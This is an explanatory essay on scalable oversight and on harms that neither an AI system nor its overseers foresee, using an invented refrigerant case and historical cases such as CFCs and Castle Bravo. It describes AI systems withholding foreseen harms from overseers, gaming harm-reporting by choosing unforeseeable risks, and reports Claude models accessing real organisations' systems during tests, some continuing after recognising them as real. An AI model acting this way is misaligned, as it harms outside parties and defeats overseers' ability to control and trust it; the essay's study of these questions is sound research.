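# Scalable oversight when neither the AI nor its overseers foresee the consequences

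## Scalable oversight and harms that nobody foresees

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that studies how people can judge the work of AI systems when that work is too hard or too long for them to check directly. The overseer is the person or group who judges the work, such as an engineer who reviews code, a company that trains a model or a public body that rules on a new chemical. Other AI systems may help the overseer. Most methods in the field assume that the AI system has information or skill that its overseer lacks, and try to make it available to the overseer. This leaves open what happens when a proposal has a harmful side effect that neither the AI system nor the overseer has foreseen.

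### Why people cannot check the work directly

AI systems now write at least 75 percent of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to company reports cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The paper also quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, known as roon, described having to ask a second copy of the company's model Astra to read what the first copy had produced. Bodkin and colleagues chose these remarks to support a proposal for auditing what research staff understand, and a few remarks cannot show how common it is for researchers to leave the code unread. Anthropic's figures give some support to the remarks, though. The company reported that in August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26 percent of its research and development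 work, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. As Bodkin and colleagues observe, a person can do all of that without understanding the result.

With enough time, overseers could in principle get through the sheer volume of material, but they may also lack the skill to judge it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and saw how good it was only after the game. They could settle the question because Go has fixed rules and a final score, but most engineering and policy work has no comparable final score. When an AI system proposes something strange in that kind of work, it may have discovered something people missed, or it may have found a bad plan that happens to score well.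 Farquhar and colleagues warn that overseers cannot count on being able to tell which.

An overseer could wait to see a decision's results before judging it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers this for economic policy, where a person might judge a decision by several years of growth figures, but rejects it as a way to train AI systems because the feedback comes too slowly. Waiting also can't prevent a serious harm, because the feedback comes only after the harm has happened.

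### Four methods

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to strengthen the overseer's judgement before the results are known. Four of these come up often. They remain largely confined to theory and experiment. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge, and each is rewarded for winning. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the method with the choice of a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds better until the Alaska debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The Bali debater replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until it reaches a statement simple enough for the judge to settle. The judge sees only the line of argument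 that two strong debaters chose, not everything that could be said about either place. The method depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues put forward as a hypothesis to be tested.

Amplification splits a hard question into easier ones that a person with AI help can answer, and then combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues give the example of identifying the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. A person who cannot take in the whole document breaks the question into parts, gives each part to a copy of an AI model, and uses the replies to compose an overall answer. The model then trains on these answers. The next round begins with a better assistant, so the person can attempt harder questions. In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written program did the splitting instead of a person, on five small computational tasks such as finding the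 distance between two points in a network. The model learned the tasks almost as fast as one that trained on the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments do not show whether people can split up real problems in the same way.

A prover-verifier protocol is a set of rules by which a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1980s as interactive proofs. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) applies it to AI, with the model as the prover and a person, or a program that consults a person sparingly, as the verifier. The verifier relies on a few well-chosen checks, without trusting the prover or repeating its work. A useful protocol is sound, meaning that the verifier rarely accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does, and complete, meaning that an honest prover can get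 a true claim accepted.

The two properties conflict when the verifier is a person who makes mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser checking whether a conference schedule contains any clashes. The organiser picks one of the schedule's requirements at random and compares it with fixed records. If the schedule has *J* requirements and breaks at least one, the check has at least a 1/*J* chance of exposing the fault, however well the AI system argues. Further checks make a false claim less likely to get through, but they also give the organiser more chances to reject a sound schedule by mistake. Suppose, with made-up figures, that one entry in twenty is wrong in a false claim, and that a reviewer performs 98 percent of checks correctly and rejects the claim at the first failure. Even if the reviewer makes no mistakes,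 thirty random checks have a 0.95³⁰ chance of missing every fault, or about 21 percent. If every mistake counts as a failure, a true claim has a 0.98³⁰ chance of passing the same thirty checks, or about 55 percent. With sixty checks, these chances fall to about 5 and 30 percent.

Other researchers use the same arrangement to train models. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), one learning system, the prover, argues for an answer whether or not it is correct, and a second, more limited system, the verifier, learns which arguments it can rely on. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) has the prover play two roles, one honest and one "sneaky", so that the verifier also practices on wrong solutions designed to convince it.

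Process-based supervision judges an AI system by the steps it takes and the reasons for them, rather than by its results. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from the research organisation Ought, compares this with the way engineers came to trust the James Webb Space Telescope, which they expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Ought favours this approach for two reasons. First, nobody has results to train on for long-range questions, such as the effects of a policy over thirty years. Second, a system trained on measured results will eventually learn to make the measurements look good, because nobody can turn an instruction such as "don't cause side-effects we wouldn't like if we understood them" into something a training process can use.

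MONA, a training method described by Farquhar and colleagues, applies a similar rule. The overseer rewards an action for looking useful in advance, and its later consequences never affect the reward, so training relies on the overseer's foresight, good or bad, instead of experience. This gives the system no incentive to pursue long plans that the overseer cannot follow, but the system also misses excellent plans that nobody can follow.

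### When the AI does not know either

The usual case for scalable oversight relies on knowledge that the AI system already has. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, describes the ideal overseer as one who knows everything that the AI system "knew" when it produced an output and who rightly endorses that output. Here "knew" covers learned tendencies as well as facts the system could report. Debate is supposed to serve this ideal because a debater that gives less than its best answer is easy for its opponent to criticize. Some accounts of prover-verifier protocols build the same assumption into their definitions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), for example, defines completeness as a guarantee for an honest prover "with genuine knowledge".

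In early work on debate, Irving and colleagues remark that two debaters cannot usefully argue over a coin toss if nobody ever reveals the coin. Their concern was that a judge needs some evidence the debaters cannot fake. The problem is worse when the debaters have not seen the coin either, as is the case with harms that nobody foresees.

Experiments have mostly looked at the easier situation, in which one side already has the answer. In Irving and colleagues' trial, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels, and the debaters, who could see the whole image, chose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most findings on debate come from settings of this kind, in which the experimenters withhold reference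 material from the judge. Such results measure how well a method passes on a fact that one side holds, so they are weak evidence about how it would perform when neither side knows the fact.

Shah and colleagues call harm that an AI system causes unknowingly a mistake. In their example, a system that runs a power grid overloads a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance. Misalignment, as they define it, requires that the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Their strategy does not cover mistakes, because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, to handle them as it handles human mistakes. That is reasonable for a power line, which engineers can inspect and repair. It is less convincing for the uses that Shah and colleagues themselves hope for, such as AI systems debating the best design for a new carbon capture technology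 before a panel of scientists. They want oversight to help confirm that the design has no "unforeseen problems", but an overseer who understood every reason the system had for its design would still not learn of a problem that played no part in those reasons.

The methods may also uncover harms that nobody foresaw, although they are not usually justified on that basis. A debater rewarded for finding flaws has a reason to search for them, and may work out a consequence it had not considered when the debate began. Someone who breaks a question into parts may notice a part that nobody had examined. How much the methods can uncover depends on the kind of ignorance, and above all on whether the harm follows from available facts or would only show up in a new observation.

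### An invented case: the refrigerant

This case and its figures are invented. An AI research system has designed a new refrigerant, the fluid that carries heat out of refrigerators and air conditioners. The developer wants to sell it worldwide. A panel of nine people, including chemists, a toxicologist and an atmospheric scientist, must approve or refuse it. Refusal also has drawbacks, because the fluids now in use warm the climate when they leak, and the new one would cut the electricity used for cooling by a tenth.

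The panel receives a six-thousand-page file. It opens with a written argument that the refrigerant is safe, covering each hazard in turn, from fire and poisoning to climate and drinking water. The rest includes the molecule's structure and a method for making it, laboratory measurements of its efficiency and flammability, a ninety-day study of rats that breathed it, and computer simulations of how long it lasts in the air and what it breaks down into. The panel may question the AI system, have a second copy of it argue for refusal, and order laboratory tests that take up to six months.

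Nine people cannot read the whole file closely, so they will have to sample it or get help. They can repeat a flammability measurement, but not the search in which the system discarded four million other molecules. They can only partly check the simulations, because the system wrote the code and estimated many reaction rates that nobody has measured. No six-month test can show what happens when hundreds of millions of appliances leak for forty years into air, soil and water that already contain thousands of other substances. The panel can examine each hazard on the list, but it cannot confirm that the list is complete, because the file contains nothing about hazards that were left out.

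Now suppose that one of the breakdown products does serious harm. If the AI system knew this and left it out, a second copy rewarded for exposing the first could tell the panel. But if neither copy has thought of the harm, the second copy attacks what it can find, perhaps the small number of rats, and the first answers well. Panel members who divide the file into smaller questions get sound answers to the questions they thought of asking. Random checks of the measurements all pass because the measurements are correct, and a review of the system's working methods finds nothing careless. The panel could end its inquiry with the same record it would have for a harmless refrigerant.

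## Sorting what is unknown, and to whom

The refrigerant panel needs to know whether the AI system is hiding a harm, has information about it that nobody asked for, or has never thought of it, because each case needs a different remedy.

### Two ways of sorting harm

In 2022, a participant in a discussion among AI safety researchers classified harms by what the AI system intends and foresees. The system may cause harm on purpose, for example to stop people from switching it off. It may foresee harm as a side effect and go ahead anyway. Or it may not realise that its plan will do harm. This last case ranges from negligence, where the system could have worked out the consequence but did not, to harm it would have missed however hard it tried. The discussion was about human extinction and began with the worry that an AI system could wipe people out without ever thinking about them, but the classification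 also applies to smaller harms.

Better reporting by AI systems could leave the overseer with fewer hidden harms but more unforeseen ones. Suppose a developer finds a reliable way to make AI systems report the harms they foresee, and rejects every plan with a serious harm in its report. A system that still gains from approval has a reason to defeat the reporting method. It also has a reason to favour plans whose harms it cannot foresee, since it can truthfully report that it knows of none.

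Shah and colleagues classify harm by whether the AI knew it would cause it, instead of whether it intended to. They call the harm misalignment if the AI knew and a mistake if it didn't. To count as a mistake, the harm must also come from a fairly short run of outputs, which excludes slow changes in society that no single system causes, and the user must not have asked for it, which excludes misuse.

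"Knowing" has an unusually broad meaning here. Behaviour counts as misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI system could in principle predict, and which must therefore be present in the system or its training. The system need not be able to put this factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe (a small program that reads one piece of information from a model's internal activity) to detect it. For example, an assistant that praises an argument because the user likes it has an intrinsic reason for the praise, even if it cannot report that reason.

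Extrinsic reasons lie in the system's surroundings. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that makes a joke about death to a user who is at a funeral. The joke would normally be funny, but nobody has told the system about the funeral. Their overloaded power line is a similar case. They also class it as a mistake when an AI system designs a new compound with unexpectedly destructive properties, like ice-nine, a fictional material in a Kurt Vonnegut novel. It matters to an overseer that these examples differ in who knows, or can find out, the missing fact. The user knows about the funeral and an engineer can inspect the line, but perhaps nobody knows what the compound will do.

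### A harm that the AI could have worked out

The two schemes treat negligence differently. Suppose an AI system has learned that a fluid breaks down into a certain acid and that this acid damages crops, but has never put the two facts together. Under the 2022 division, this is plainly harm that the system does not realise. Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, the answer depends on how one reads "in principle". The system could predict the damage from what it has learned, which suggests an intrinsic reason and therefore misalignment. But a probe might find both facts in the system and no trace of the conclusion, which suggests a mistake.

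One of their own examples shows the difficulty. An AI system took a sarcastic remark seriously and recommended glue to make cheese stick to pizza, which they class as a mistake. A language model that can write recipes almost certainly contains the information that glue is not food. If "knowing" includes everything a probe could find, the system knew enough to reject the advice but didn't use that knowledge. Training may also have caused the failure. If developers reward quick and confident answers, a system may learn not to check its work. That habit is an intrinsic reason for the failure, even if the system has no representation of the particular harm.

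Shah and colleagues leave the case to their ideal overseer if it counts as misalignment, and to ordinary safety engineering if it counts as a mistake. The overseer would have both facts about the acid but would still need to combine them. Someone has to do the missing reasoning in either case, so it helps to separate such harms from those caused by hidden knowledge or by facts that nobody has yet observed.

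### Four kinds of ignorance

Together, the two schemes give four kinds of ignorance, according to where the information is when the overseer has to decide. A harm is *withheld* if the AI system knows of it and keeps it from the overseer. It is *known but never asked for* if the system knows of it and would disclose it in answer to the right question, but nobody asks. It is *derivable* if nobody has noticed it, although it follows from the available facts. It is *underivable* if it cannot be inferred from those facts and only a new observation can reveal it.

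A fact counts as available if the AI system or the overseer has it or could look it up before the decision. The damage to the power line is therefore derivable if a maintenance log records the fault, but not if nobody has inspected the line. "Known" is still used broadly, to include information that a system holds but cannot put into words. The system's motive matters only where it leads to concealment, because an overseer can rarely observe a motive directly.

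The table applies the four kinds to the invented refrigerant. In each case, the harm is that one of its breakdown products collects in farm soil and stunts crops.

| Kind | What the AI system and the panel know | What could reveal the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The AI system's simulations predicted the damage, and it left them out of the file because the panel might refuse approval. | A second AI system with a reward for exposing the first, or a search of the first system's records |
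| Known but never asked for | The AI system estimated the damage while it was comparing four million molecules. The panel asks about people, climate and drinking water, but not about crops. | A question about crops |
| Derivable | The file gives the rate at which the product builds up in soil. A published study gives the dose that stunts crops. Nobody has compared the two numbers. | Someone, or an AI system, with the time and a reason to make the comparison |
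| Underivable | The product is harmless until a soil microbe converts it into something else. Nobody has observed this, and no existing data or theory predicts it. | An experiment with the right soil, or damage in the field |

The boundary between derivable and underivable depends on time and equipment. The panel could compare two numbers in an afternoon. But if working out the damage from known chemistry would take a computer thirty years, the damage is derivable only in theory, because the panel must decide within six months. Whether a harm is known, derivable or underivable can also vary from person to person. If a rival company has seen the microbe convert the product but has not published the result, the harm is known to that company and underivable for everyone on the panel.

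### Why someone can know the facts and miss the consequence

A person can have all the facts and still not know what follows from them, but the usual formal models of knowledge do not allow this. They represent a person's knowledge as the set of possible states of the world that the person cannot rule out. The person knows a claim if it is true in all of those states. If two facts are true in all of them, anything that follows from the two facts is too. In such a model, anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic knows every theorem, and derivable harms cannot exist.

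In the late 1980s the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern changed the model to fit ordinary reasoners. They distinguished implicit belief, which includes everything that follows from what a person believes, from explicit belief. A person explicitly believes a claim only if they implicitly believe it and are aware of it. Awareness can be a list of the claims the person has in mind, which may include two premises but not their conclusion. It can also be the set of claims whose truth the person could work out within a given time, which suits a panel with a deadline. When nobody has compared the two numbers about soil and crops, the panel believes implicitly, but not explicitly, that the refrigerant stunts crops. The model doesn't explain how anyone comes to believe such a claim explicitly.

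Economists have studied a deeper form of ignorance, in which a person has never conceived of an event at all. In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed that the usual models cannot represent this. They began with three modest conditions on what it means to be unaware of an event:

- A person who is unaware of an event does not know that it has happened, and does not know that they do not know.
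- Nobody can know that they are unaware of some particular event, because to name the event is to be aware of it.
- A person who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

If the panel is unaware of crop damage, then by the last condition it is also unaware of that unawareness. The opening condition applies to this second unawareness too, so the panel does not know the statement "the panel does not know that it is unaware of crop damage." But nobody can ever know about such unawareness, so the statement is true in every possible state. The usual models assume that people know whatever is true in every state, so the panel would have to know the statement, which is a contradiction. So in such a model, nobody can be unaware of anything.

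The result matters for risk assessment because the ordinary use of probability depends on the same kind of model. An assessor lists the possible outcomes and divides 100 percent among them, so an outcome the assessor has never conceived of gets no probability of its own. If the panel gives 3 percent to the hazards on its list and 97 percent to none of them occurring, the unlisted possibility that the refrigerant ruins harvests falls within the 97 percent, and the panel will count it as safe. Since people can know in general that they overlook things, the panel can add an entry for "something else" and guess a number, but it still could not work out which experiment to order or how much damage to expect. An AI system that gives percentages has the same problem.

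### Telling the kinds apart

An overseer cannot see which of the four kinds applies, but can test for it, most simply by asking. Shah and colleagues describe an overseer who asks an AI system for the main side effects of its plan. In their account, the system either answers honestly or decides to hide the effects, and that decision would show up in its internal workings. This works for harms that the system knows about and connects with the question, but not for harms of which it is honestly unaware. If the refrigerant's designer replies that it knows of no serious side effect, the harm may be withheld, derivable or underivable, or there may be no harm.

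The wording of the question also matters. The panel can ask a narrow question about crops only if it has thought of crops. A broad question, such as whether the panel would regret its approval, leaves the AI system to judge what people would regret, and the panel might never notice some effects it would object to. A language model may also answer as people usually answer such questions, without using what it has learned about the molecule.

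Probes can help with information that a system hides or cannot express. To build one, researchers usually collect examples with and without a factor, then train the probe to distinguish them using the model's internal activity. They must therefore know which factor to look for, and would have to suspect crop damage before they could build a probe for it. A probe for deception in general would avoid this problem, but it would find nothing in a system that was not trying to deceive. A positive result can also mislead, because a complex enough probe may combine two facts in the model's activity and produce the conclusion itself. The overseer would then mistake a derivable harm for one that the system already knew.

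The panel could test whether a harm is derivable by giving the AI system another week to reason, or by starting fifty fresh copies with the same file. If one copy finds the damage to crops, and the panel can trace the argument back to documents it already had, the harm was derivable. A failed search proves much less, because the next copy might have succeeded. The panel can sometimes show that more reasoning will not settle a question it has already asked. For example, if the predicted damage is severe at one plausible reaction rate and negligible at another, and nobody has measured the rate, somebody has to measure it. There is no comparable test for questions that nobody has thought of.

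### How often the error is unintended

If capable AI systems rarely caused harm without knowing it, an overseer could concentrate on detecting concealment. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. They gave a model the same task at least thirty times and split its error into bias, the error in its average answer, and variance, the scatter of individual answers around that average. They call variance as a share of total error "error-incoherence". It is zero when the model fails in the same way every time and one when its errors follow no pattern.

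The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from the first half of 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, 500 programming problems, and questions such as whether the model would accept being switched off. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time to one question of this last kind, but Hägele and colleagues chose that example because its answers varied so much.

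Across these tasks, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty explains part of this, because models spend longer on hard questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore also split each model's attempts at the same question by median length. The longer attempts were much less consistent, although accuracy was about the same in both halves. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

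In the programming tasks, a model's error-incoherence on a single check rises automatically as its performance improves. The model either passes or fails each automatic check of its code. If it passes a check in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Error-incoherence, which is variance as a share of error, is therefore *p*. A model that passes nine times out of ten scores 0.9, and one that never passes scores zero. This effect cannot explain why longer attempts were less consistent at similar accuracy, but it is a reason to be cautious about comparisons between larger and smaller models.

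Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The variance they found supports the view that many errors serve no goal. The bias is harder to interpret. They associate it with consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, but a model can also give the same wrong answer thirty times because it lacks a fact. For the same reason, every copy of the refrigerant's designer might overlook crops without meaning any harm. Their tasks also had known correct answers and, in their judgement, well-specified goals. They expect bias to matter more where developers specify the goal badly.

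The same distinction limits what an overseer can learn by running many copies of a model. Hägele and colleagues tested o4-mini on science questions and averaged its answers in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. Extra copies can therefore catch a consequence that the model identifies only some of the time, but not one it always misses, and their agreement could then create false confidence.

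Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) offers evidence from outside a benchmark. It covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the open internet. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, the outside company it worked with on the tests. So the staff did not intend the models to reach real systems, and the models began with false information.

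The models' later beliefs were less simple. The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test* describes the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, but it never stopped of its own accord. In two of the runs, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 concluded in its reasoning that its next action was unacceptable, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. An internal research model stopped when it realised that it had reached a real system.

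Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own. Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* reports the company as saying that in most cases they acted while "holding a false belief about whether the environment was real". Anthropic is judging its own products here, partly from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect everything that influenced them. Its account fits the beginning of each incident better than the end. A model that acts on a false instruction makes a mistake in the sense that Shah and colleagues use. Mythos 5 had good evidence against the instruction and explained it away, which is closer to negligence. In two runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that a system was real and carried on anyway, which is hard to describe as unknowing.

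The kind of ignorance also changed during the tests. At the start, the risk to outside organisations was derivable, because a check of the network settings would have revealed the open connection. Once a model recognised that a system was real, it had information that the staff lacked and were not asking for. The earliest incident dates from January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. An earlier search of about 141,000 test records had missed it. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further incident of similar severity. A search on that scale was possible because the staff by then knew what to look for.

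## Four historical cases, sorted by what could have been known

The invented refrigerant has a real predecessor in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which came into use around 1930 as a safe fluid for refrigerators. More than forty years passed before anyone worked out that they destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Three other cases bear on the difference between derivable and underivable harms: a nuclear test, a calculation about whether a bomb could ignite the air, and a warning about synthetic bacteria that do not yet exist. Hindsight tends to make every harm look derivable, because a connection seems obvious once someone has made it. To judge a case fairly, we have to ask what people had measured or discussed at the time, and whether they could have worked out the rest by further argument.

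### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Early refrigerators used fluids that could burn, corrode metal or kill people when they leaked. According to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, CFCs seemed likely to remove all these dangers. The brand Freon had 15 percent of the refrigerant market by 1938, and by 1968 annual sales of aerosol cans that used CFCs had reached 2.3 billion.

An assessor in 1930 who tested CFCs for the hazards people had in mind, such as fire, corrosion and poisoning, would have correctly judged them safe on those counts. Industry chose CFCs largely because they hardly react with anything, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). But the same property caused the harm, because a molecule that reacts with nothing near the ground stays in the air until it drifts up into the stratosphere, the layer between roughly 10 and 50 kilometres that contains most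 of the planet's ozone.

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the argument that linked CFCs to ozone. They had begun by asking what eventually happens to a CFC molecule, which is not obviously a question about safety. CFCs barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere passes through them. Only the harsher ultraviolet light at heights of 20 to 40 kilometres breaks them apart. Molina and Rowland estimated that one common CFC would last 40 to 80 years in the air and another 70 to 150 years. When the molecule breaks, it releases a chlorine atom, which destroys ozone in two steps:

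Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged and can begin again, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. To judge whether this mattered, Molina and Rowland compared chlorine from CFCs with nitric oxide from high-flying aircraft, which was already a concern. At 1972 production rates, CFCs would eventually release about 50 million chlorine atoms per second above each square centimetre of the Earth's surface. Other researchers had estimated that the same number of nitric oxide molecules from a fleet of these aircraft would reduce total ozone by 6 percent. Chlorine could also destroy ozone considerably faster than nitric oxide does.

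Most of the material for this argument was only a few years old. In 1971 researchers described how nitrogen oxides destroy ozone. In 1973 one group published measurements of how fast the chlorine compound reacts, and others reported finding CFCs throughout the lower atmosphere, in amounts close to the total industry had ever made. Molina and Rowland added their own laboratory measurements of how strongly the two CFCs absorb ultraviolet light. So by about 1973, someone who knew atmospheric chemistry and wondered where the molecules went could have derived the harm. The engineers and toxicologists of 1930 could have argued for years without finding it, because nobody had most of these facts. By the time the harm could be derived, the product was already on sale around the world, and no approval made in 1930 would have prompted anyone to look again.

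The loss over Antarctica surprised even scientists who accepted the 1974 argument. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, noted that recent models had predicted only small changes in ozone for at least another decade. Researchers had built those models for a latitude of 30 degrees north, and often accepted the results "by default" as estimates for the whole globe. But measurements in Antarctica showed that spring ozone had already fallen considerably. By 1984 the ozone layer above Halley, a British research station, was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. *Antarctic Ozone Changes*, a chapter of a 1988 international assessment, puts the loss by 1987 at more than 50 percent overall, and at 95 percent in places between 15 and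 20 kilometres up. None of the photochemical models had predicted a change of that size.

The models left out reactions on the surfaces of particles. Thin clouds form in the Antarctic stratosphere during the polar winter. Some chlorine compounds do little damage as gases, but reactions on the cloud particles turn them into forms that sunlight can split, which releases large amounts of active chlorine in spring. Atmospheric chemists proposed this explanation in 1986, and it fitted the observations. Farman and colleagues had suggested a different chemical cause the year before, so even the people who found the loss did not immediately know why it happened.

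Scientists knew that their models had this gap. Molina and Rowland warned in 1974 that they had considered only reactions between gases, and that "essentially nothing is known" about how chlorine reacts on particles in the stratosphere. *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Chlorofluorocarbons* (Rowland, 1996) cites work from 1982 that reported clouds in the polar stratosphere. Someone who put the warning and the clouds together could have suspected in 1982 that the models might fail over Antarctica, but could not have calculated the ozone loss, because nobody had yet measured how fast the reactions run on ice. More argument might have led someone to check the Antarctic records sooner, but they would still have needed those records.

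The measurements did not immediately settle the matter either. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the three discoverers, told UKRI that he first thought the loss was perhaps peculiar to Antarctica and "only of scientific interest." The Nobel Prize's *Press release* for the 1995 chemistry prize, which Molina and Rowland shared, describes a debate about whether natural climate variation or industrial chemicals caused the loss. Researchers needed further observations to tell which.

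### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb design, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT). The device produced 15 megatons, more than any other American test.

The usual explanation is that the designers counted on the lithium-6 in their fuel to feed the explosion and overlooked a contribution from the lithium-7. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* attributes the error to the lithium fuel. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about legal challenges to a particle collider, uses the lithium-7 story as an example of an incomplete model, then raises the question of whether the collider's safety argument could be equally flawed.

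The story seems to be wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that modern calculations at Los Alamos give lithium-7 only a minor part in Bravo's yield. Surprised, they asked the Lawrence Livermore laboratory to run the problem on its own computer codes, and the results were similar. The paper does not include the calculations for readers to check, but agreement between two laboratories is better evidence than a story repeated for decades. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the original prediction, perhaps in the equations that describe how materials behave under extreme pressure, but concede that nobody may ever fully understand the real reason.

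Part of the old story holds up. Lithium-7 can produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that serves as fusion fuel, and nobody had studied this reaction in detail before the test. In Bates and Chadwick's judgement, physicists already knew enough by 1954 to have expected it. A paper published on the day of the test put the rate at about a seventh of the modern value, although it covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen. By July, when the test had given physicists a strong reason to look, one at Los Alamos had used mostly existing data to estimate the rate to within about 8 percent of the modern value. But if Bates and Chadwick are right, the reaction wasn't the main cause of the error. Accident investigators can find a real gap in what the designers knew and still have the wrong explanation.

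The size of the explosion was also less of a surprise than the story suggests. In *Castle Bravo*, an official history, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) describe a telegram of 18 February 1954 in which the designers told the test's scientific leaders that the yield could be as high as 15 megatons. The designers' most probable figure was much lower, but they advised allowing for 15 megatons in safety planning. William Ogle, who led the scientific group and had pressed them for an official estimate, had already ordered his staff the previous December to plan aircraft distances around a yield of more than 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a private reference site, gives an expected range of only 4 to 8 megatons. The official history is the better source because it relies on dated messages, although Kunkle and Ristvet worked for Los Alamos and a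 defence agency, which have an interest in how people remember the test.

Ogle distrusted the designers' best estimate and left room for an error of unknown origin, so he did not need to find the flaw in their prediction. His precaution protected the aircraft crews against a large explosion because he knew what one would do to them.

It did not protect the people on nearby atolls. Fallout exposed about 665 islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to excessive radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the higher yield made this worse, but that Bravo would have contaminated inhabited islands even at its design yield. The height and shape of the cloud depend only weakly on the yield, and a 7-megaton test in the same series produced a cloud of similar size.

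This harm was derivable, and to some extent people knew about it. The test staff knew that an explosion over a reef throws up coral debris, which quickly falls back to earth, and they had developed barge testing partly to reduce such fallout. They fired Bravo over a reef anyway because its measuring instruments needed to stand on land. Before each test, they also marked out a wedge-shaped danger region, which they did not allow to include inhabited islands. The winds at important heights then differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, which was within the normal error. Anyone who had considered an ordinary forecasting error could have seen that the atolls might be at risk.

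A false explanation of the fallout also spread. On 31 March Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that the wind had failed to follow the predictions. Nine days later the test's commanders told the commission that the forecast and actual winds had differed only slightly. Even so, according to Kunkle and Ristvet, the story of a sudden wind shift became perhaps the most enduring part of the legend.

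### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Physicists in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, considered a much larger danger, that a nuclear explosion might start a reaction among nitrogen nuclei in the air that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* records a remark that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind." In 1946, a year after the first nuclear explosions, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculations in the Los Alamos report LA-602. The bombs exploded by then had not ignited the air, and the concern was with larger ones.

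The physicists had already thought of this harm and needed to find out whether it followed from what they knew about nuclei and radiation. Their argument starts from the condition that the reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it. Reactions between nitrogen nuclei supply the energy. Hot electrons cause most of the loss by giving off radiation, which escapes the region because air is so transparent to it.

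The physicists did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, because nobody had measured it. They therefore adopted a policy of exaggerating the danger. In their most pessimistic calculation, they assumed that nuclei would react whenever they came close enough to touch. They also assumed that each reaction released a large amount of energy and that all of it stayed where it was produced. They then compared losses with gains:

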